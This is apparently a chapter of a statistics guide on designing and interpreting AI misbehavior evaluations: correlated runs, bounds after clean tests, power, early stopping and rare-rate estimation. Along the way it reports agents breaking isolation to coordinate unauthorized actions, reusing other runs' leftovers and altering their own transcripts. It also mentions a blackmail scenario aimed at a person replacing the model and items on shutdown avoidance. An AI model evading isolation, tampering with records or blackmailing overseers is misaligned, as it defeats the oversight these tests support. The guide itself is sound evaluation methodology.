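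An *auditing model* plays the user and varies its approach to draw out misbehavior. If it keeps notes on what worked in run 12, run 13 is a harder test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, treats a whole campaign as the unit, so an expert who sends a hundred probes, adapting each to the last reply, has done one trial. An independent repeat starts again from the beginning with a different operator or random seed and no shared state. Real attackers learn from their failures, and a tester who wants to reproduce this can let the auditing model learn within each run.

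### Two isolation failures in 2026

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through a shared service during a July 2026 evaluation, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a set of 122 runs later that month in which agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online.

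At the busiest stage of the OpenAI incident, 533 of the connected agents were active, and over 90% of them quickly joined the same unauthorized activity. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents influenced one another's behavior through their messages, so we can't use the standard error of about 1.3 percentage points that independent decisions would give. The 90% describes one group with one history. If the evaluation were repeated and no communication channel formed between the agents, the rate might be close to zero. The 533 agents therefore provide little more information than a single observation about how often an isolated agent would do this.

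OpenAI had rebuilt the shared service days earlier, which erased its messages, but agents were soon communicating through it again. Erasing what agents have written is therefore not enough if they can still write to the same place.

AISI counted 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of its 122 runs, but it explains that these were not separate incidents and that most came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. If those 43 runs were independent, the rate is 21%, with a Wilson interval of about 11% to 35%. That interval is too narrow if some of the nine runs acted on material that an earlier run had left online. The 21% may also be the wrong rate to estimate, because runs that began with that material already online were in a different scenario from runs that began without it.

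Some of the AISI runs also shared a faulty prompt, which led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the task within the intended limits. AISI says this does not fully explain the behavior, since some agents with correct instructions acted the same way. Still, a reset would have restored the faulty prompt every time.

### How much linked runs are worth

Suppose a tester makes n runs in batches of b, where a batch is a group of runs that share something, such as a machine or an account. Each run is scored 1 if it misbehaves and 0 if it doesn't, so each score has variance v = p(1−p), where p is the probability that a run misbehaves. Let r be the correlation between the scores of two runs in the same batch. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines this correlation as the share of total variance that comes from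 differences between groups.

The variance of a batch's total is the sum of its b variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair of different runs. There are b(b−1) such pairs, each with covariance rv, so

variance of a batch's total = bv + b(b−1)rv

Dividing by b² gives the variance of the batch's average, (v/b)[1 + (b−1)r]. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) uses the same expression for a group of correlated ratings. If the n/b batches are independent of one another, averaging them divides the variance by n/b:

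variance of the estimated rate = (v/n) × [1 + (b−1)r]

The *effective sample size* is the number of independent runs that would give the same variance. Since N independent runs have variance v/N,

effective sample size = n / (1 + (b−1)r)

Survey statisticians call the denominator the *design effect*. It follows from the earlier formula for scenarios, B/m + W/(mk), after replacing scenarios with batches and setting r = B/(B+W).

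For 100 runs in batches of 10 with r = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the runs are worth 100/2.8, or about 36, independent runs. If 30 of the 100 misbehave, the plus-or-minus formula for independent runs gives an interval of 21% to 39%. Allowing for the correlation widens it to about 15% to 45%. At a misbehavior rate of 30%, a correlation of 0.2 means that a run has a 44% chance of misbehaving if another given run in its batch did, and a 24% chance if that run did not.

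The table shows what 100 runs are worth for other batch sizes and correlations.

| Batch size | r = 0.01 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99 | 95 | 83 | 67 |
| 10 | 92 | 69 | 36 | 18 |
| 50 | 67 | 29 | 9 | 4 |
| 100 | 50 | 17 | 5 | 2 |

Even a tiny correlation between runs can substantially reduce the information in a large batch. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined differences between models on a benchmark with about 859 questions per subject. The median correlation within a subject was only 0.001, yet the median design effect was 1.88, so the questions provided just over half as much information as the same number of independent questions would.

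Adding runs to a single batch helps less and less, because the batch's effective sample size can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between runs. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found the same effect when judge models rated the same item ten times. On one benchmark, the correlation between ratings was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Asking a judge model about the same transcript ten times is therefore a poor substitute for another run.

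Batches often differ in size. The average size is a reasonable approximation for b if the sizes are similar, but it can be badly wrong if one batch is much larger than the rest. The exact replacement for b is the sum of the squared batch sizes divided by n. For example, if 100 runs consist of one batch of 91 and nine single runs, the average size is 10, which gives an effective sample size of about 36 at r = 0.2. The exact replacement is 82.9, which gives an effective sample size of only about 6.

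The formula also assumes that all pairs of runs within a batch are equally correlated. But state left over from a run affects only later runs, and it can change the misbehavior rate itself. Neither a larger sample nor a wider interval corrects the resulting bias.

### Checking for dependence

Marker files are the most direct check on the reset. At the end of a practice run, the tester writes a unique random string into each layer the agent could change, including its memory, its folder, the package cache and its test account. After the reset, a script inside a new run searches for the strings. If it finds one, the reset missed that layer. Singh also planted a file outside the containers and confirmed that neither the agents nor the judge models could reach it, and that both could still do their jobs. Checking that they still work is necessary because a container too broken to read anything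 would also pass the first check.

Markers test a reset only in the places where someone put them. Singh's containers still had network access, and Singh claims isolation only for the file system. In the AISI runs, the reset could have removed a marker on the local machine but left the material online.

Testers can also look for a trend in run order. If state left over from each run accumulates, later runs should differ from earlier ones. This check is weak in small tests. With 100 runs and a rate of about 30%, the difference between the first and second halves has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the true rate would have to shift by about 26 points between halves to give an 80% chance of detection. A trend can also have a cause other than leftover state, such as a change in the provider's model. And if the first run contaminated all the others, the remaining 99 may show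 no trend.

Comparing batches can reveal dependence between runs that checking run order misses. If ten batches of ten runs are independent and the misbehavior rate is 30%, the number of misbehaving runs per batch should have a variance of about 2.1. If runs in the same batch have a correlation of 0.2, the expected variance rises to 5.9. A standard test would detect that correlation roughly three times in four. It would miss a correlation of 0.05 about three times in four, even though 100 runs with that correlation give only as much information as 69 independent runs. Finding no significant correlation across ten batches is therefore weak evidence that the runs are independent.

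The tester can also repeat part of the test under much stricter isolation, with one run at a time on its own machine and its own accounts. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) reports a coding test in which an agent based on the Qwen3.8-27B model used shortcuts in 19 of 60 trials under default settings, which raised its score from 50% to 65%. The audit found none under isolation. Looking for shortcuts was much more informative than comparing scores would have been, since a 15-point gap between two sets of 60 runs could easily be luck. In misbehavior tests, strict isolation may also remove web access or make the scenario less believable, and either could change the rate even if the runs are independent.

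Finally, the tester can search transcripts for signs of other runs, such as their ID numbers, account names or marker strings, or mentions of a "previous agent". Such searches produce false alarms. Singh's scanner flagged ordinary phrases such as "1-based" that also appeared in the visible task material, so a person had to inspect the matches. Searches also miss coded references and cases where an agent used a leftover file without realizing that another run had made it.

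A more serious limit is that an agent may be able to change the record. Wijk and colleagues found altered passages in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though all the alterations they saw were small. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) conclude in *Benchmark Contamination* that a transcript is not sufficient evidence once an agent has broken through the isolation. The tester then needs records the agent cannot reach, such as network logs, and should examine them for every run, because finding no problem in one inspection of the scenario does not rule out problems in later runs.

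### What to do with linked runs

The tester should first stop the test and find the earliest point at which one run could have affected another. Runs that finished before that point are still usable. The tester should then repair the reset, check it again with markers, and replace the other runs.

Excluding every run that could have reached another run's leftovers, whatever the run did, is safer than excluding only the runs that visibly used them. Agents that explore widely may be both more likely to find leftovers and more likely to misbehave, so excluding only the runs that used them can bias the rate by making the remaining runs look too safe. Excluding only the runs that both used leftovers and misbehaved would be worse.

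If replacing the runs is too expensive, the tester can put all the runs that could have affected one another into one batch and analyze whole batches, as Li and colleagues did when they resampled entire vending-machine simulations. Kaur warns against entering the effective sample size into an exact binomial interval, which requires a whole number of independent runs. Kaur recommends reporting the ordinary interval alongside one that accounts for the correlation between runs. A beta-binomial model, for example, gives each batch its own rate drawn from a common distribution. Both methods need a reasonable number of batches, and neither removes the bias if state left over from earlier runs changed the rate.

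When every run could reach the same leftover state, all the runs form a single batch, and a tester cannot estimate r from one batch. The runs can still show that a behavior is possible, so the tester can report a serious incident but cannot defend a rate. AISI presents its findings this way, saying that it cannot yet tell how likely the behavior is in other contexts.

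## Deciding how many runs to make

The number of runs a test needs depends on what the tester wants to learn. About 30 runs are usually enough to see a behavior at least once if it occurs 10% of the time, but telling apart two models with rates of 10% and 20% takes about 200 runs of each. Showing that a rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million runs without an incident. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below assume independent runs of a single scenario.

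### Seeing a behavior at least once

If a behavior occurs with probability p in each run, a run is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once needs this probability to be 5% or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The result is rounded up to a whole number of runs. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so n is roughly 3/p.

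| Behavior rate (p) | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it | Runs for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| One in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

The tester has to choose p, the lowest rate worth catching, before the test. A test of 299 runs will probably catch a behavior that occurs in 1% of runs, but it has only a 26% chance of catching one that occurs in 0.1%. Kaur applied this calculation to eight publicly available safety test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. If a model gave harmful answers 0.1% of the time, running all 2,100 prompts would still produce no harmful answers in 12% of attempts.

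Two things can raise the number of runs needed. If the judge detects only 80% of incidents, a behavior that occurs in 1% of runs is detected in only 0.8%, and the tester needs 373 runs instead of 299. A tester who wants at least three examples to study, since one transcript may be a fluke of wording, needs 628 runs even if the judge detects every incident.

The third complication is correlation between runs, which makes incidents cluster and so raises the chance that a test finds none. Suppose the runs come in batches of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between runs in the same batch. Under the beta-binomial model, the chance of missing a behavior with a 1% rate in 300 runs rises from 5% to 12%, and the tester would need about 430 runs to bring it back to 5%.

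### Bounding a rate after a clean test

Suppose the tester has finished n runs and seen nothing. The rate need not be zero, but high rates are now implausible because they would probably have produced an incident. The usual one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean test would have had exactly a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the misbehavior rate is 13.9% after 20 runs without misbehavior, 3.0% after 100 and 1.5% after 200. The *rule of three* approximates this limit as 3/n, where n is the number of runs, and gives 15%, 3% and 1.5%. Other interval methods give slightly different limits.

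Medical researchers have used the rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons when many were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. Drug-safety staff use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that it also applies to subgroups of patients. Testers can likewise apply it to individual scenarios. If 30 runs of each of ten scenarios are all clean, the upper limit is 1.0% for the average rate across the ten but 9.5% for any one of them.

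The detection formula and the upper limit come from the same equation, but the formula is used to predict a result from an assumed rate, while the limit is calculated from the result when the rate is unknown. For example, a behavior that occurs in 1% of runs has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 299 runs. If a behavior of unknown rate never appears in 299 runs, the 95% upper limit on its rate is 1%. As with any confidence interval, the 95% describes the method, which sets the limit too low in at most 5% of tests. It is not the probability that the rate is below 1%.

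Suppose a developer must show that a system misbehaves in less than 1% of runs. In a test of 299 runs, the system passes only if it never misbehaves. A system with a true rate of 0.5% is well below the limit, yet it has only a 22% chance of passing. For an 80% chance, its rate would have to be about 0.075%. The developer can agree in advance to a larger test that allows some incidents. Either 473 runs with at most one incident or 628 with at most two would support the same 1% limit.

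### How a prior changes the bound

To say how probable different values of the rate are, a tester needs a *prior*, a distribution that describes what they believed about the rate before the test. A common choice is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, which carries about as much information as having seen a incidents in a + b earlier runs. After n clean runs, the updated distribution, the *posterior*, is a beta distribution with parameters a and b + n.

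If the tester starts by believing that all rates from 0 to 100% are equally likely (a = b = 1), then after n clean runs there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)). This is 13.3% after 20 clean runs, almost the same as the ordinary limit. But Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that other supposedly neutral priors give very different answers when there are no incidents. Another standard choice, a = b = 0.5, lowers the limit after 100 clean runs from 2.9% to about 1.9%, and the limit approaches zero as a and b do.

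They therefore recommend a prior based on real knowledge. In their example, a new contrast agent for X-rays has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the rate of such reactions. The old agent caused them in 0.15% of patients, and a prior centered on that figure lowers the limit to 0.11%.

A tester could use a previous model's record in the same way, but much of the reassurance may come from the prior. With a = 1 and b = 999, which corresponds to one incident in 1,000 earlier runs, the 95% limit is 0.30% before the new model has run at all and 0.27% after 100 clean runs. The 100 runs barely change the limit, so the conclusion depends on the new model resembling the old one. That resemblance is often in doubt when the new model was trained differently, so a tester who reports such a limit should also report the limit without the prior.

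Winkler and colleagues also warn that using a cautious upper limit as the error rate can understate a risk. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first to test positive in a screening program, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The estimated probability that she had the disorder was 1.8% with the rule-of-three limit as the false-positive rate, but 5.3% with the average of their posterior distribution. Similarly, if a misbehavior monitor has never raised a false alarm and the tester assumes the highest plausible false-alarm rate, the monitor's first alarm will look less serious than it should.

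### From a clean test to a deployment

Multiplying the upper limit by the number of deployed runs gives the highest expected number of incidents that the test has not ruled out.

| Clean runs | 95% upper limit | Expected incidents per million deployed runs at that limit | Chance of a clean test if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 139,000 | 98% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30,000 | 90% |
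| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 | 82% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9,900 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 | 5% |

A few hundred clean runs are weak evidence that a widely used system will not misbehave. A model that would cause 1,000 incidents in a million runs has a 74% chance of getting through a 300-run test without one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found many cases in which a "safe" model rarely produced harmful outputs but would still produce them at the scale of a deployment.

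The true rate may be far below the limit, so the third column is not a forecast. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same problem with drugs, where the rule of three can overstate the frequency of a side effect that nobody saw in the trials. Still, a clean test is weak evidence that a much longer series of runs will also be clean. If all rates were equally likely before testing, 300 clean runs leave about a 50% chance that the next 300 will also be clean, and only a 3% chance that the next 10,000 will be.

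Only deployed runs that resemble the scenario count here, and they may be a small share of the total. Suppose an email agent makes a million deployed runs, and in 100 of them it learns a compromising secret about someone who is about to replace it. If 300 test runs of such a scenario are clean, the upper limit is about one expected incident across those 100 deployed runs, but the test gives no limit for the other 999,900.

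### Telling two rates apart

Comparing two models, or one model under two sets of instructions, usually takes more runs than finding a behavior. The tester can report a difference when the rates are equal, or miss a real difference. Testers conventionally allow a 5% chance of the first error. The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, and 80% is a common target.

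Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a standard formula for the number of runs of each model, which follows from two conditions. Let p₁ and p₂ be the true rates, d the gap between them and p̄ their average. If the rates were equal, the observed gap would have a standard error of √(2p̄(1−p̄)/n), and the tester announces a difference only if the observed gap exceeds 1.96 times that. If the rates really differ by d, the observed gap varies around d with a standard error of √((p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂))/n). For 80% power, d must lie 0.84 of these standard errors above the threshold. Adding the two distances, setting the sum equal to d and solving for n gives

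n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1−p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂))]² / d²

For rates of 10% and 20%, the average is 15%, and the formula gives (0.99 + 0.42)²/0.01, or about 200 runs of each model. With 200 runs, the threshold is an observed gap of about 7 points. The true gap of 10 points is about 3 points above that threshold, or 0.84 times the standard error of 3.5 points.

| Rates to tell apart | Runs of each model for 80% power |
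|---|---|
| 80% and 96% | 64 |
| 10% and 20% | 199 |
| 40% and 50% | 388 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,319 |
| 0.5% and 1% | 4,673 |
| 79% and 80% | about 25,600 |

Halving the difference you want to detect roughly quadruples the number of runs you need, as Hickey and colleagues point out. Anthropic's 100 runs per model in the blackmail test were more than enough to distinguish a blackmail rate of 96% from one of 80%, but far too few to distinguish 80% from 79%.

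Real comparisons often use fewer runs than this. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) compares three models on ten agent prompts, with 240 or 270 answers per model to each prompt. Rates of 4.1% and 9.3% on one prompt differed significantly (p = 0.016), but rates of 3.3% and 7.1% on another did not (p = 0.064). If 3.3% and 7.1% were the true rates, a test with 240 answers per model would detect the difference only about 46% of the time, and 80% power would require about 550 answers per model. The non-significant result is therefore not evidence that the models behave alike on that prompt.

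The significant result is also weaker than it looks. The paper makes three comparisons on each of ten prompts and does not correct for their number, so we would expect one or two of the 30 p-values to fall below 0.05 by chance. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons. This gives a threshold of 0.0017, and the result's p-value of 0.016 is far above it.

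*Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of whether agents that refuse a harmful request in words still carry it out with their tools, uses this correction. It had about 252 runs per model and condition and reports 80% power to detect differences of 10 to 13 points. That range appears to assume the uncorrected 5% significance threshold. With the correction for the study's 18 planned comparisons, the detectable difference rises to roughly 14 to 17 points. It is probably higher still, because the three runs of each configuration were correlated.

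When models are compared over many scenarios, the formula must also include the variation between scenarios. Running both models on the same scenarios removes much of that variation, and Miller gives a version of the formula for this design. In Miller's example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Using ten times as many questions with one answer each would reduce it to about 4.2 points with the same total number of answers.

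Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement in a coding agent requires running each agent through the 500-issue benchmark nine times, or 4,500 runs per agent.

### Stopping early

Runs cost money, so testers want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But the usual formulas for estimating the misbehavior rate and its confidence interval assume that the number of runs didn't depend on the results. If it did, the estimate or the interval can be badly wrong.

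Suppose a tester stops at the first incident and reports one divided by the number of runs. If the true rate is p, the average of the reported rates over many such tests is

p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p)

If a tester stops at the first incident and reports one divided by the number of runs, the reported rate will average 4.7% when the true rate is 1%. About one test in 100 has its incident in the first run and gives a rate of 100%, which alone adds one percentage point to the average. The tester can avoid this bias by deciding in advance to stop at the kth incident, with k at least 2, and reporting (k − 1)/(N − 1), where N is the total number of runs. If the fifth incident comes in run 400, the estimate is 4/399, or 1.0%, rather than 5/400, or 1.25%.

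A tester who only wants a pass or a fail can stop at the first incident without affecting the result. A plan to make up to 300 runs and stop at the first incident is as likely to finish without one as a plan to make all 300 regardless. The 1.0% limit for a clean test is therefore unchanged, and a system that fails usually needs fewer runs.

Stopping at a convenient result is more dangerous. A tester might make 20 runs, discard them if one contains an incident, and start again until a set has none. Each set can have up to a 5% chance of producing a limit that is too low, so with five attempts the chance can reach 23%. Comparisons have the same problem. Pocock's *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978) calculates how often a researcher who checks for significance at the 5% level as the data come in will find a difference between two identical treatments. The chance is 8% with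 two checks, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 37% with 100, and it approaches 100% as the checks continue.

*Sequential* designs account in advance for checking the results before all the runs are finished. Pocock's method uses the same stricter threshold at every check. With five checks, a difference counts only if its p-value is below about 0.016, and the maximum number of runs needed to tell a 10% misbehavior rate from a 20% rate rises from about 200 to 245 for each model. The O'Brien-Fleming method starts with a very strict threshold and relaxes it at later checks. In simulations, *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that adding one interim check with this method raised the maximum from 500 subjects per group to between 502 and 519, depending on the allowed reasons for stopping early.

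*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies Pocock's method to model evaluation. A tester can stop when a difference is clear, when the rate is clearly above or below a chosen threshold, when the interval is narrow enough, or when a useful result has become unlikely. On a leaderboard of 206 models that process images and text, stopping at an interval of plus or minus 2.5 points cut the cost by 80%. The method assumes that observations are independent and that results roughly follow a bell curve. The bell-curve assumption fails for rare behaviors, since 100 runs at a rate of 1% produce one incident on average.

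For a rare behavior, the tester can instead divide the 5% error among a few planned checks. With three checks, each upper limit uses 0.05/3 in place of 0.05, which changes the rule of three from 3/n to about 4.1/n. If the third check comes after 400 clean runs, the two earlier chances to stop raise the limit to 1.0%, compared with 0.75% for a test with a single check.

*Wald's sequential probability ratio test*, from the 1940s, checks the results after every run. The tester chooses two incident rates to distinguish, say 1% and 5%, and keeps a running score of how much better one fits the results than the other. An incident is five times as likely at 5% as at 1%, while a clean run is slightly more likely at 1%, so one incident offsets 39 clean runs. If the tester allows a 5% chance of wrongly accepting either rate, the test accepts the lower rate after 72 clean runs with no incidents, or after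 111 clean runs and one incident. It accepts the higher rate if two incidents occur in the first eight runs. If the true rate is 1%, the test takes roughly 110 runs on average, compared with about 180 for a fixed test with the same error rates. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* warns that Wald's procedure may go on indefinitely if the true rate lies between the two chosen rates, so the tester should also set a maximum number of runs.

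A *confidence sequence* lets the tester stop at any time for any reason, as *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. It is a series of intervals, one after each run, built so that there is a 95% probability that all of them contain the true rate. The intervals are wider than they would be for a fixed number of runs, and some versions are too wide for rare behaviors. With the formula in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026), the interval after 300 runs extends about 10 percentage points on each side of the estimate, so 300 runs without misbehavior would give an upper limit of about 10% instead of 1%.

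### Optstop

AISI has released a free tool called optstop, described in *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), that automatically decides when to stop. As results arrive, it updates a Bayesian estimate of the success rate for each task and for the whole group of tasks. It stops when the 97% interval is narrower than a chosen width (5 points in the main tests) or when more data barely narrows it. Tasks should come in random order, so that the early ones are not all easy or all hard.

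Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, each with about 200 tasks and ten repeats of each task. Optstop would have saved 57% to 97% of the planned trials, and its scores differed from the scores from the full set of trials by an average of 0.6 percentage points. However, the tests used capability benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing. In the pass-or-fail settings, the success rates were about 5%, 50% and 83%, whereas many dangerous behaviors are much rarer.

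AISI's *Optimal stopping* acknowledges that stopping is most dangerous when successes are rare. If the estimated rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, which makes it collect more data. None of the nine settings triggered this safeguard, so Pilditch tested it separately on simulated data with a success rate of 0.65%. Without the safeguard, optstop stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%, about four times the true rate, whereas with it, optstop continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8%.

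In that simulation, though, Pilditch had set the safeguard to apply below 10% rather than the default 1%. An early estimate of 2.7% is above the default threshold, so the standard settings might not have prevented the mistake. The software's group model also cannot assign any task a rate below 0.25%, so it cannot show that a behavior occurs less than once in 1,000 runs. In another simulation, its nominal 94% intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time.

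Misbehavior tests that use optstop should score an incident as 1 and a clean run as 0. The safeguard applies only to scores near zero, so if clean runs are scored as 1 instead, rare incidents leave the score near 100% and the software stops early. A higher threshold and a narrower target width would also help. AISI suggests trying the tool first on finished tests, then in a "shadow mode" that makes every planned run and only records where it would have stopped. For safety tests, staying in shadow mode is sensible until someone has validated the tool on rare misbehavior.

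### Weighing cost against severity

The more harm an incident would do, the lower the rate worth looking for. Suppose a run costs $3 and the system will make 100,000 comparable runs in use. Checking for a 0.1% behavior takes 2,995 runs and costs about $9,000. That rate would mean about 100 incidents in use. If each is a rude email that costs $20 to put right, the total damage is $2,000 and the test is not worth its price. Deleted customer databases at $50,000 each would bring the damage to $5 million, and the tester should then look for much lower rates as well.

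Kaur turns this comparison into a formula for choosing between two hypotheses, an unacceptable rate and an acceptable rate half as high. Let L be the loss from deploying an unsafe system divided by the loss from delaying a safe one, and let O be the odds, before the test, that the rate is unacceptable. Deployment makes sense only if the results reduce those odds by a factor of at least L × O. For L = 100 and even odds (O = 1), that takes 915 clean runs if the unacceptable rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

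A single incident in many runs can be evidence for the lower of two possible rates. If the rate is either 1% or 0.5%, seeing only one incident in 520 runs makes the odds in favor of 0.5% nearly seven times higher than they were before, because a 1% rate would have produced about five. But if the incident is severe enough, even 0.5% may be unacceptable.

If the tester cannot make the required number of runs, Hickey and colleagues suggest calculating the statistical power that a feasible number would give. They also suggest counting a broader outcome that occurs more often. In the blackmail scenario, for example, the tester could count every hostile act against Kyle Johnson, including the anonymous message to his wife. This makes differences easier to detect, but the resulting rate no longer measures blackmail alone.

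For the most severe behaviors, even one incident in a million runs may be too many. At $3 each, the 3 million runs needed to check for that rate would cost $9 million. If each run took ten minutes and the tester could do 100 at a time, all the runs would take almost seven months, and the developer might well have replaced the model by then. Checking for such low rates requires methods that do not depend on waiting for incidents.

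## Estimating rates too low to count directly

Counting a one-in-a-million behavior directly takes millions of runs, but testers can estimate its rate from far fewer in several ways. They can measure how likely each of many prompts is to produce the behavior and extrapolate from the prompts most likely to do so. They can collect incidents from a related model that misbehaves often and correct for the difference between the two models. Or they can divide the rare event into stages that are each fairly common. Each approach uses an assumption in place of the missing incidents, so its value depends on how well its estimates match direct counts. Nearly all such comparisons so far involve short texts.

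### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one answer to it shows the behavior. In a small test, a model may refuse two prompts every time even if their elicitation probabilities are one in a thousand and one in a trillion. If the behavior is a specific text, the tester can calculate its probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, without waiting for the model to write it.

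The forecast takes five steps:

1. Draw prompts from the same population as those expected in use, and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note S, the share of all the tested prompts that score at least that high.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = a × score + b. The slope a is negative because fewer prompts reach higher scores.
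5. Among n prompts in use, the worst should score about where S = 1/n, so its score is −(ln n + b)/a. Convert this back with p = exp(−exp(−score)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, which gives a straight line.

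Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million, and the worst prompt has a probability of one in 10,000. If the line passes through those two points, the magnitude of ln p shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The worst of 10,000 prompts should produce the behavior about 0.2% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%.

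The same line also gives forecasts of the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and of the chance of at least one incident when the model answers each of n prompts once. The chance of an incident can be high even if no single prompt is likely to cause one. For example, if each of 100,000 prompts has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one incident is 63%.

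To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these requests and compared the forecasts with the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 because some were off by much more. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method, and in a safety test an underestimate is usually worse than an overestimate.

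Most of these tests used the probability of one exact sentence, although many other sentences would be equally harmful. In a smaller test with 10,000 prompts, Jones and colleagues instead sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a revealing keyword. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, but these probabilities were high enough to measure by sampling. They also tested 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that set a model's role) on multiple-choice questions about a model seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecast probability for the worst system prompt was off by about 5 percentage points on average. A model that picks the power-seeking option in a quiz may act differently when it has real tools.

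The forecasts extend at most about three orders of magnitude beyond the test. They depend on only ten prompts, assume that prompts in use come from the same population as the tested ones, and miss any trigger absent from the tested prompts.

The method also requires many prompts, so it cannot estimate the rate in one fixed scenario. A tester could write several hundred variants of the blackmail scenario and use them to forecast the highest rate among a larger number of variants. A very low rate for one exact wording is weak evidence about the same request in other words. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a model reworded each of 309 harmful requests 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B rose from about one in 7 million with the original wording to one in 700 with the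 worst rewording.

### Importance sampling

Multiplying token probabilities gives the probability of a single text. When many different texts count as the behavior, the tester can estimate their total probability with *importance sampling*, which draws samples from a *proposal*, usually a variant of the model under test that shows the behavior more often.

Let p(x) be the probability that the model under test writes text x, and q(x) the probability that the proposal writes it. Let h(x) be 1 if x shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. The behavior rate is the total probability of all the texts that show it. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing:

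rate = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

The right-hand side is an average over texts from the proposal. The tester can therefore draw n texts from the proposal, give each the *weight* w(x) = p(x)/q(x), and compute

estimate = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) h(xᵢ)

This estimate is correct on average if the proposal can produce every misbehaving text that the model under test can produce, but a single estimate can still be far off.

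Suppose the model under test makes an explicit threat in 0.02% of runs and a veiled one in 0.08%, so the true rate is 0.1%. The table compares two proposals and, for simplicity, treats each kind of threat as a single text.

| Kind of threat | Model under test | Even proposal | Weight | Lopsided proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0.02% | 10% | 0.002 | 50% | 0.0004 |
| Veiled | 0.08% | 40% | 0.002 | 0.01% | 8 |

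In 100 runs of the even proposal, about 50 contain a threat. Each of these has a weight of 0.002, so the estimated rate is 50 × 0.002/100 = 0.1%, with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points. Direct sampling would need about 100,000 runs to reach the same standard error.

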